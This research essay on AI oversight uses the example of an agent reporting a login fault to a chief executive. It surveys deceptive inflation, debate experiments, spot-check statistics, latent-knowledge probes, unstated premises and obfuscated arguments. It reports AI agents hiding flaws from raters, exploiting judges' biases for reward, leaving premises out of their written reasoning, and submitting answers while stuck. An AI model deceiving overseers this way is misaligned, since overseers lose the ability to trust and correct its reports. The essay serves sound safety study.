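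Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). As Garber and colleagues summarise it, raters' partial view can lead to a system that deceptively presents work with hidden flaws as good. This effect is called "deceptive inflation" in AXRP's interview with one of Lang's co-authors, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024).

Later in 2024, Emmons and other colleagues found a related incentive in agents that already share the human's goals. When the human sees only part of the situation, such an agent may do best by interfering with what she observes. One reason is that an agent that wants the best outcome for her could prefer to hide a fact she would misuse, as with the human who ignores requests. These results concern idealised agents that play optimally, and they don't measure how often real systems behave this way. They do mean that good intentions alone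 don't guarantee that the overseer will see the evidence.

A rater who knows that the agent silences the logs of half the faulty systems can defend herself by giving clean logs less weight when she estimates a system's health. But real repairs that leave a clean log then also get lower ratings, so the agent gains less from making them.

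## Ways to make uninspectable evidence count

The chief executive can act on the agent's report without seeing the code, just as a patient can act on a blood test without seeing the cells. She needs a reason to think that the agent would have reported something else if the code had been sound. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that reason by comparing how probable the report is if the code is flawed with how probable it is if the code is sound. Designers can raise the ratio by having the agent show evidence it could not have forged, rewarding a second agent for contradicting the first, checking some of the agent's claims, comparing its earlier reports with what happened, or looking inside the agent.

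### Evidence the agent can withhold but not forge

Suppose the agent has run a load test on a copy of the login system to measure the share of logins that fail under heavy traffic, and the testing tool signs each result so that nobody can alter it. The chief executive thinks 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% are equally likely. The agent wants the login system shut down whatever the test found, so it wants her to believe the failure rate is as high as possible. It can show her the result or say nothing.

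If she could infer nothing from silence, she would guess the average, 40%. An agent with a result of 60% or 80% would then do better to show it, so only agents with 0%, 20% or 40% would stay silent, and the average of those results is 20%. Now an agent with 40% should show its result too. That leaves 0% and 20%, which average 10%, so an agent with 20% should also show its result. Only an agent with 0% would stay silent, so she can infer from silence that the test found no failures. She learns the result in every case, even though the agent has no wish to inform her.

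Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes it for a seller who knows the quality of a product. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes it for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer. The argument requires that showing the result costs nothing, and that the chief executive knows both which way the agent is biased and that it has a result to show.

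Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which is about companies whose investors can't tell whether the managers have any news. In the login case, suppose that half the time the load test never ran, and that the agent can't prove this. An agent may then be silent because it has no result. If only those agents stayed silent, the overseer would go on guessing 40%, so an agent with a result of 0% or 20% would gain by staying silent too. Once she allows for that, her guess after silence falls to about 31%. An agent with 40% still shows its result, but one with 20% stays silent because she will guess 31%.

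The more often the agent has evidence, the less it can hide. If the test ran nine times out of ten, the chief executive would infer about 14% from silence, so an agent with a 20% result would show it. It therefore helps to log every test where the agent can't edit the record. Even if the chief executive never reads the results, she can see from the log when there is one to ask for. No such log exists for what an agent learned in training, so nobody can tell whether it has more to show, and this is where Dye's problem is worst.

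People also have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and they often fail to. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had pairs of people play a disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders tended to withhold unfavourable numbers, and receivers were not suspicious enough when senders reported nothing. An overseer who has never heard of load tests will not even notice that one is missing.

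### Debate between agents

An agent with an interest in the outcome picks the evidence that suits it, but a second agent with the opposite interest will look for what the first left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method based on this idea, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

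The best-known test comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. Two copies of a language model, which had the story, argued for the two answers over three rounds. In the comparison set-up, called "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, and the judge could question it. In both set-ups a tool checked each quotation against the story and marked those that matched.

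| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge has the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (from an earlier study) |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

If the two answers are equally likely and the judge errs equally often on each, 88% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with 3.5 for consultancy and 1.5 for no help. Such a verdict would easily change the chief executive's mind if she started from 0.30, but not if she thought one system in a hundred had the fault. The human judges were also better prepared than she would be, because Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21, chosen for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another.

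When researchers selected the most persuasive of several candidate arguments, judges became more accurate with debate but less accurate with consultancy. The consultancy result is a reason to worry about a lone agent whose developers reward it for winning approval.

Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Model judges did best when they saw only quotations, worse when they saw quotations and arguments together, and worst when they saw only arguments. Khan and colleagues explain that without a quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right. So the experiment is close to verifiable disclosure, with two senders who want opposite things. It helps less with evidence that exists only in an agent's weights because, as Khan and colleagues note, a stronger model's "parametric knowledge" may be hard to cite or to verify with any tool.

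A judge may also lack skill rather than access to a text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases on nine tasks, with language models as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering unaided. Judges did best when they were given the article.

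When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was worse at mathematics, science or logic, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest judge did better alone. The researchers also read 12 debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw, so the judge had the evidence but could not use it.

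Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to an agent that believes its own report. A judge who heard only the adviser was about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected some more of the right ones.

### Debate experiments since 2025

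Experiments with newer models show more clearly when an opponent helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported that debate helped people judge disputed factual claims when both debaters could cite reference sources. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal returned to the harder case, where the judge sees everything, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

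The critic helped in three of the five model pairings, mainly because judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they had only the solver's own defence. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues caution that, with only five pairings, this is a hypothesis. They also found that a single critique did as well as a longer exchange, which would save an overseer time.

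Human judges have done less well without a text to quote from. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser made no significant difference.

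On a two-choice question, 57.6% accuracy is not much better than chance, and by the same conversion as before it gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The low starting point was partly deliberate, so the gain matters more than the final score. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but they report a p-value of 1.0 for that change, so it is not evidence of transfer. Panels of several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when their votes were weighted.

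The way an argument is presented can change an overseer's verdict without closing her evidential gap. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates one side used a rhetorical trick: needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. The evidence in the story stayed the same, and the trick sometimes helped the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average it moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The study used only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may contain weaker ones.

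Training meant to remove these tricks can also teach them. In reward hacking, a system learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts. Without a critic, those verdicts became less and less reliable as training went on, but with one they stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

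This worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In earlier runs, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. The limits, of up to 150 words, also stop a critic from explaining anything that needs more room.

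For the login case, these results suggest giving the second agent access to the code and rewarding it for showing that the first is wrong. Both agents should have to cite specific lines or test runs, and an engineer or a tool should confirm that these exist. The chief executive should then base the decision on the confirmed evidence, not on which agent argued better.

### Checking a sample

Sometimes an agent's report rests on thousands of small claims, so no single piece of evidence can show whether it is right. Suppose the agent works through the rest of the login code function by function and reports that it is sound. The chief executive can hire an engineer to check a random sample of the claims.

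If a share p of the claims is false, one random check turns up a true claim with probability 1 − p, and n checks turn up only true claims with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false claim, she needs this to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of claims that are false | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
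| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 1% of the claims are false, 299 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, whether there are ten thousand claims or ten million. Slightly fewer checks are enough when the total is small. A clean sample of 299 is also good evidence for every claim being true over 1% being false. The sample is certain to be clean in the first case and has only a 5% chance of being clean in the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20.

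The method fails when everything depends on one claim. Suppose the agent makes 70,000 claims, and the only false one is that a certain function never runs twice at once. The function does sometimes run twice at once, which is the race condition. A sample of 299 includes the false claim with probability 299/70,000, or about 0.4%. The engineer would have to check 66,500 claims for a 95% chance of finding it. The same clean sample now has a likelihood ratio of about 1.004, so it gives the chief executive almost no evidence about whether logins will fail.

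Penalties don't fix the method either, because they can't prevent honest mistakes and would have to be large to deter deliberate falsehoods. If an agent gains one unit by slipping in the false claim and the engineer catches it 0.4% of the time, the penalty has to be more than 230 units before the agent does better by being honest.

The engineer would do better to check the claims that matter most. If the agent can show that its conclusion depends on only 20 of the 70,000 claims, she can check all 20, though she also has to check that the list is complete. A reported fault is easier to verify than a claim that the code is sound, because it too depends on only a few claims. The agent can point to the few lines where two logins collide, and the engineer can confirm the fault by reproducing the collision, without reading anything else. So the original request, to repair a fault the agent has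 found, may leave a much smaller gap in the evidence than an assurance that there are no other faults.

The engineer should draw the random sample after the agent has committed to all its claims, and the agent should have no influence over the draw. If she recognises only 80% of the false claims she checks, she needs 373 checks instead of 299.

### When a track record transfers

An overseer can also judge a report by how earlier ones turned out, but the share of warnings that are right depends on how common faults are. Suppose engineers at other companies have followed up the agent's warnings and found that 90% were right. If half of those companies' systems had a fault, the agent could have got that result by warning about 45 of every 50 faulty systems and 5 of every 50 sound ones. If only one in ten systems like the chief executive's has a fault, then at the same rates the agent would warn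 about 9 of the 10 faulty systems in every 100 and 9 of the 90 sound ones, and only half of its warnings would be right.

The likelihood ratio is 9 in both places, so it is the figure she can carry over. Calculating it requires records of how often the agent warned about sound systems and how often it stayed silent about faulty ones. A list of confirmed warnings includes neither. Faults that never came to light will also count in the agent's favour.

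Even the ratio carries over only if the agent handles the new case as it handled the old ones. It may be good at finding slow password checks and poor at finding faults that depend on timing. Its developers may have updated it since. It may also behave differently when more is at stake, either because high-stakes cases differ from low-stakes ones or because it has been waiting for an important case in which to deceive her. A hundred honest reports about trivial faults are weak evidence against such a plan, since an agent with that plan would have made them too.

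In Tong's model, the overseer can learn from past rounds because the quality of the agent's proposals never changes. She can learn much less from an agent that reports a different fault in different code each month.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when a person should let an agent decide if she is unsure how accurate it is and how far it shares her values. The paper also considers the agent's "reach", the options it has and she doesn't. Access to better options can make an agent worth using even if its values differ somewhat from hers, but an agent with access to much worse options can be dangerous even if its values are close to hers.

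To hand over every possible decision, the overseer would need to trust the agent completely. If they share values, then whenever she learned that the agent expected some quantity to be at least a certain size, she would have to expect the same. If their values may differ, the agent would have to share every preference between options that she would have after learning what it believed and wanted. A track record is unlikely to establish either condition.

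Handing over one kind of decision requires less. In one of the paper's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice can either open it and keep what is inside or walk away with 0. If she decides alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first find out one value that is not in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would get her 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens it when he shouldn't and sometimes leaves it closed when he should open it. This lowers her average to 1.92, so Alice should narrowly prefer to keep the decision, because the loss from their different values is larger than the gain from Bob's better information.

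Alice could find this out by letting Bob choose in some rounds, making the choice herself in others and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues report preliminary simulations in which such a learner settles on the better arrangement. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because the learner has to live with the result of each trial. The chief executive could safely let the agent schedule minor repairs for a few months to see how it does, but she would not want to use trial and error to learn whether it can be trusted to shut down logins on the first day of a sale.

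### Reading the agent's internal states

If the evidence is only in the agent's weights, the overseer has nothing to sample or quote, so researchers have tried to read it directly from the agent's internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera so that the people watching still see it in place. The system may know that the diamond is gone, because it needed to understand the tampering to predict the picture.

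They propose training a "reporter", an extra component that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers in cases they are confident about. But at least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. One translates the information the system holds into an answer. The other predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. The two reporters' answers differ only when the people have been fooled, which is when a correct answer is most needed.

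More training examples of the same kind can't separate a reporter that translates the system's internal workings from one that imitates people's answers. If some of those answers are wrong, training favours the imitator. Imitation might also be easier to learn, since translating the internal workings of a very capable system into human terms could be harder than predicting what people would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complex reporters, and describe a case in which each could fail.

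In the login case, engineers would label systems as sound or faulty and train a reporter on the agent's activations. The translator would report a race condition that the agent had detected. The imitator would report what the engineers would conclude from a review, so it would call the code sound if they would have missed the fault.

Experiments on language models have run into a version of this problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for truth without human labels by searching a model's activations for a direction that gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, as truth should. But Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many other features have the same property, and that such methods tend to pick up whichever is most prominent. If the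 prompt mentioned a character's opinion, the method could detect that opinion instead.

Supervised methods have done better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recover the right answers anyway. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested probes on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones, but the researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust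 defence.

If these rates carried over to the login case, a probe's result would have a likelihood ratio of about 95 or more, far above anything in the debate experiments. But the researchers could grade the probes only because they knew the right answers, and the 2021 problem is about questions whose answers nobody knows. A chief executive who buys access to another company's agent also can't inspect its activations.

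Designers can at least test whether a reporter translates what the agent knows or imitates human reviewers. A specialist plants subtle faults in copies of the login system, and a second group of engineers reviews the copies. The faults they miss are the useful ones, because an imitator trained on ordinary reviews would call that code sound, while a translator would not if the agent had noticed the fault. The test covers only faults that some specialist knows how to plant.

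## Premises the agent leaves unsaid

Suppose an engineer reproduces the collision between two logins. The chief executive now understands the fault and has good evidence of it. But the agent's case for an evening's shutdown still depends on the premise that traffic will be heavy next week, which the agent hasn't mentioned. If the company has just moved its sale to next month, she would refuse the shutdown if she heard that premise, but will probably approve it if she doesn't.

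Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that to show Dorieus has won a contest whose prize is a crown, it is enough to say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows that the Olympic prize is a crown. The listener supplies the missing premise, which works as long as she has it in mind and it is true. The agent's argument also leaves out a premise, but the chief executive doesn't have that premise in mind, and this week it is false.

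### Why speakers leave premises out

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) describes what speakers can safely omit. Something is common ground if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that the others accept it, everyone believes that the others believe this, and so on. Something can also become common ground without anyone asserting it. In one of Stalnaker's examples, a man declines lunch because he has to pick up his sister. A listener who didn't know he had a sister accepts without comment that he does. Philosophers call this accommodation.

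Accommodation is harmless here because the man knows whether he has a sister. If the agent writes "we should repair this before next week's rush", it presupposes the rush in the same way, but it knows less about the sales calendar than the chief executive does. She may let the phrase pass even though she would have objected to a plain statement that next week will be busy. The agent may then take her silence for agreement.

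In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan argue that people in conversation look for evidence that they have been understood, and stop when they have enough for their current purposes. Face to face, a puzzled look can show that the listener hasn't understood. An overseer who clicks "approve" gives the agent much less evidence, because the click doesn't show which premises she had in mind.

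Speakers also misjudge what their listeners know. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber had one group forecast several companies' earnings. They told a second group the actual earnings and asked it to predict the first group's forecasts. The second group's predictions leaned towards the actual figures, although ignoring those figures would have made the predictions more accurate. Trading in an experimental market roughly halved this error.

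In her 1990 doctoral dissertation, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about 50% of the songs, but listeners recognised only three out of 120, or 2.5%. The listeners heard only knocking, without the tune that the tappers heard in their heads.

The agent is in a similar position if it has a traffic forecast in its working memory when it writes to the chief executive. But these experiments were done on people, and an AI agent may leave out a premise for another reason, such as not noticing that it was assuming anything.

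### What an approval leaves open

An overseer may approve an agent's argument that rests on an unstated premise she would reject if she heard it. Suppose the argument has 12 unstated premises, and she would reject each with a probability of 3%. If the rejections are independent, the probability that she would reject at least one is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. With 40 premises, it is about 70%.

Without the assumption of independence, the same 3% per premise could produce a wide range of results.

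| Unstated premises | Lowest possible chance of an objection | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 14% | 15% |
| 12 | 3% | 31% | 36% |
| 40 | 3% | 70% | 100% |

The lowest figure applies if she would reject either all the premises or none of them, and the highest if her objections overlap as little as possible. Real premises tend to share causes. The date of the sale, for example, affects how heavy traffic will be, how much an evening's shutdown would cost and whether engineers are free. If the 12 premises fall into four groups of three that she would accept or reject together, the chance of an objection drops to 11%. The figure that assumes independence is therefore probably too high for most arguments. Differences in how likely she is to reject each premise matter much less. If she would reject six of them with probability 1% and six with probability 5%, the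 figure that assumes independence is still 31%.

Many objections would also leave the decision unchanged. If only one rejected premise in five would reverse it, the figures that assume independence fall to about 7% for 12 premises and 21% for 40. At 7%, an agent that asks for approval once a day would still get about two wrong approvals a month.

A mistaken approval can also affect later repairs. The agent may have relied on the rule that it should repair every race condition immediately, regardless of traffic. If it treats her approval as acceptance of that rule, it will apply the rule to the next fault, and she still won't know the rule exists.

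### Agents that assume instead of asking

An agent often lacks a premise itself, guesses and carries on. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents do this. It takes 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half questions to be answered from a database, and removes or makes unclear three to five pieces of necessary information in each. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is about countries in the Middle East, a region whose boundaries people draw differently.

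The agents could use a tool called ask_human, which stood in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model behind the tool compared each question with a list of the gaps and gave the missing information only if the question addressed one of them. The researchers also ran the agents with all the information supplied from the start.

| Model | Database tasks passed with full information | Passed when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Software tasks passed with full information | Passed when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
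|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives slightly different rates for the best models, 38% on database tasks and 12% on software.

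Pass rates fell partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never passed without help, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent asked about each gap independently with probability 61%, it would find all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time. The share of gaps the agents asked about is more informative than the pass rate, and no model reached 40% on software tasks.

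Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. On database tasks, 76–88% of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs. These models seldom noticed that anything was missing, so having the tool made little difference to how they failed. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of the failures that the classifier attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. An overseer who saw only the answer would not know that Claude had been stuck.

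The benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent states its assumption and carries on. An agent that answered the pit-stop question and added "I counted stops under 25 seconds as quick" would fail the task, but the overseer could correct the assumption in a few words. The simulated colleague always knows the answer and is always available to give it. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more often.

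Another experiment tested whether models disclose a premise they have used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason not to treat an agent's written reasoning as a complete list of its premises.

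A model can score well at finding the missing premise in someone else's argument by relying on superficial cues. Niven and Kao, in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), used a test in which a model chooses between two candidates for the missing premise. In one argument, Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The correct premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The language model BERT scored 77%, close to the 80% of untrained people, but much of this came from cues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in correct candidates. When the researchers added a reversed version of each argument so that the cues cancelled out, no model scored above 53%. Today's models are far stronger than BERT, but the reversal is still a good check on any tool meant to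 find hidden premises.

### Steps that experts leave out

Experts also leave things out when they are trying to explain everything. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, studied how maths tutors respond to mistakes by children in the first five years of school. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step procedure. Cho and colleagues instead asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from 320 real tutoring exchanges, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake.

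They then recruited 85 to 99 people with no experience of maths tutoring for each kind of guidance. After reading the guidance, each participant replied to five students' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared each reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance the novices received | How far their replies fell short of the experts' |
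|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from the interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from the exchanges, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from the exchanges, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices who received the unrestricted steps scored about as well as the experts, and 0.52 points better than novices who received the experts' own account. Nearly all of that advantage was in caring, where the difference was 0.82. The difference in usefulness, about 0.2, was not statistically significant. In the unrestricted steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the student's effort and ends with encouragement. The experts' account includes encouragement only as one of ten options within a step, where a novice would miss it.

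This explanation is incomplete, because the steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any exchanges also mention the student's confidence and motivation, yet they helped no more than the experts' account did. One difference is that those steps tell the tutor to consider the student's feelings, while the better version includes what to do about them.

GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and scored the results, which could favour its own style. As a check on the scoring, Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies, and the tutors agreed well with one another about overall quality. A tutor's habit also differs from a premise about next week's traffic. Still, the study suggests that an overseer who wants to know what an agent takes for granted can look at its past decisions as well as its explanations. If the agent recommended an immediate shutdown for every race condition it found, in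 quiet weeks and busy ones, it wasn't relying on a traffic forecast.

### Getting the premises stated

The simplest remedy is for the agent to list its assumptions before the overseer decides. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a US government guide for intelligence analysts, recommends that analysts list theirs and illustrates this with the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. Investigators assumed, among other things, that the killer was a white man acting alone and driving a white van, but the killers were two black men in a blue car. The guide doesn't test whether listing assumptions prevents such mistakes.

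The agent should write its list of assumptions after it has investigated. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The model could not tell that a term was ambiguous until it had seen several columns that might fit. An agent that lists its assumptions when it receives the job will miss most of those it makes later.

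Limiting the length of the list also has a drawback. When the researchers held GPT-4o's guidance to three steps, it lost most of its advantage, and none of the three steps dealt with encouragement. But an overseer won't read 40 assumptions for every request, so the agent has to put the important ones first.

The agent can do this by marking the assumptions that would reverse the decision. At the earlier figures of $10,000 for the shutdown and $50,000 for a failure, and with the fault confirmed, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of heavy traffic is above 20%. The agent can therefore write, "If you think the chance of heavy traffic next week is below 20%, refuse." It doesn't need to know her sales calendar to write this, only that the calendar matters.

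Testing one assumption at a time can miss combinations. Say the agent puts the chance of heavy traffic at 90%, so that the repair saves $45,000 on average and costs $10,000 in lost evening sales. If the chance were only 50%, the repair would save $25,000 and still be worthwhile. It would also be worthwhile at the original chance if the evening's sales were worth $30,000. With both changes, it would cost $30,000 to save $25,000. An agent that tested the two assumptions separately would mark neither. Twelve assumptions make 66 pairs and 40 make 780, which an agent can check easily but a person cannot.

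The agent can mark only the assumptions it has noticed, so someone else should look for the rest. The best searcher is a person or system with a different background. The head of sales, who can't read the code, would spot the traffic assumption before an engineer would. If two searchers work separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many assumptions both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. If one searcher finds eight assumptions and the other finds six, including four of the first one's eight, then the second searcher found half of the first one's list. If she found half of all the assumptions, there are about 12. Together they have found ten, so about two are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both searchers tend to notice the same things, as two copies of one model probably would.

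An agent that raises every possible assumption is no help. Trinh and colleagues therefore score agents on both precision, the share of their questions that identify a real gap, and the share of gaps they find. They combine these in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low. An agent that asked 50 questions and found four of five gaps would score only 14.5%.

They also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated, so asking was worthwhile whenever the model put the chance of finding a gap above one in four. At the end it received a further reward based on the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and passed more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also helped with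 software tasks, and vice versa. Thirty tasks is a small test, but the result suggests that some of the agents' silence comes from how developers train them.

### A flaw that neither side can find

If the agent states every premise, the argument may be too long for a person to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may be able to check reasoning in a form that is short for it but far too long to write out in steps a person could judge. Designers of debate between AI systems hoped to get around this by having the debaters explore only the disputed part of the argument. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other picks the one that looks wrong, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

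This works only if the second debater can tell which smaller claim is wrong. For example, a quick test can show that a very large product of two primes has factors without finding them, and finding them may be beyond any computer. A dishonest debater can argue that the number has no factors by claiming that there are none below a certain point and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The dishonest debater can split whichever claim the honest one challenges in the same way.

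In 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their collaborators reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems. The debater defending a wrong answer could often build an argument from many plausible steps, one of which was false, and an equally expert opponent couldn't find the false step without going through every one. The researchers called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

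Such an argument is easy to construct in logic. A debater who wants to defend the false claim that the login system is sound can toss a coin in secret and make two claims. The first is that if the coin landed heads, the system is sound. The second is that if the first claim is true, the system is sound. Together they imply that the system is sound. Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the coin landed heads, only the first claim is false, and if it landed tails, only the second is. Either way exactly one claim is false, and nobody who hasn't seen the coin can say which. The debater can then split each claim in the same way with a new coin. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. A real debater would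 use statements that looked relevant to logins instead of a coin.

The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can barely tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Honest experts face the same problem because they often reach a conclusion through concepts and experience that the judge lacks, and the argument they would have to write for a layperson can be much longer than their own reasoning.

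### Scoring probabilities instead of picking the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives probabilities for how those claims will turn out, including in combination. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. That probability is checked against what the estimator's answers at the next level imply or, at the last level, against a person's verdict. If the prover called the direction correctly, it gains in proportion to the size of the error. Otherwise it loses.

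Suppose the login code has 1,024 functions, exactly one is faulty and neither system can identify it. The prover claims that the code is sound and divides it into halves. The estimator replies that one half contains the fault and that either half is equally likely to be the faulty one. This reply implies that the code as a whole is not sound, but it doesn't locate the fault. The prover picks one half and divides it again. After ten rounds it reaches a single function, which the estimator calls sound with probability 1,023 in 1,024.

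A person then checks the function. If the prover has said that the probability is too low, it gains 1/1,024 when the function is sound and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is faulty. These gains and losses average zero over many debates, so the prover gains nothing by hiding the fault. Under the old rules, the honest debater would have had to guess the right function, succeeding once in 1,024 debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that keeps a dishonest prover's average reward low. This holds even for obfuscated arguments. An honest prover can reliably earn a reward, but only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim that might come up and the argument is stable.

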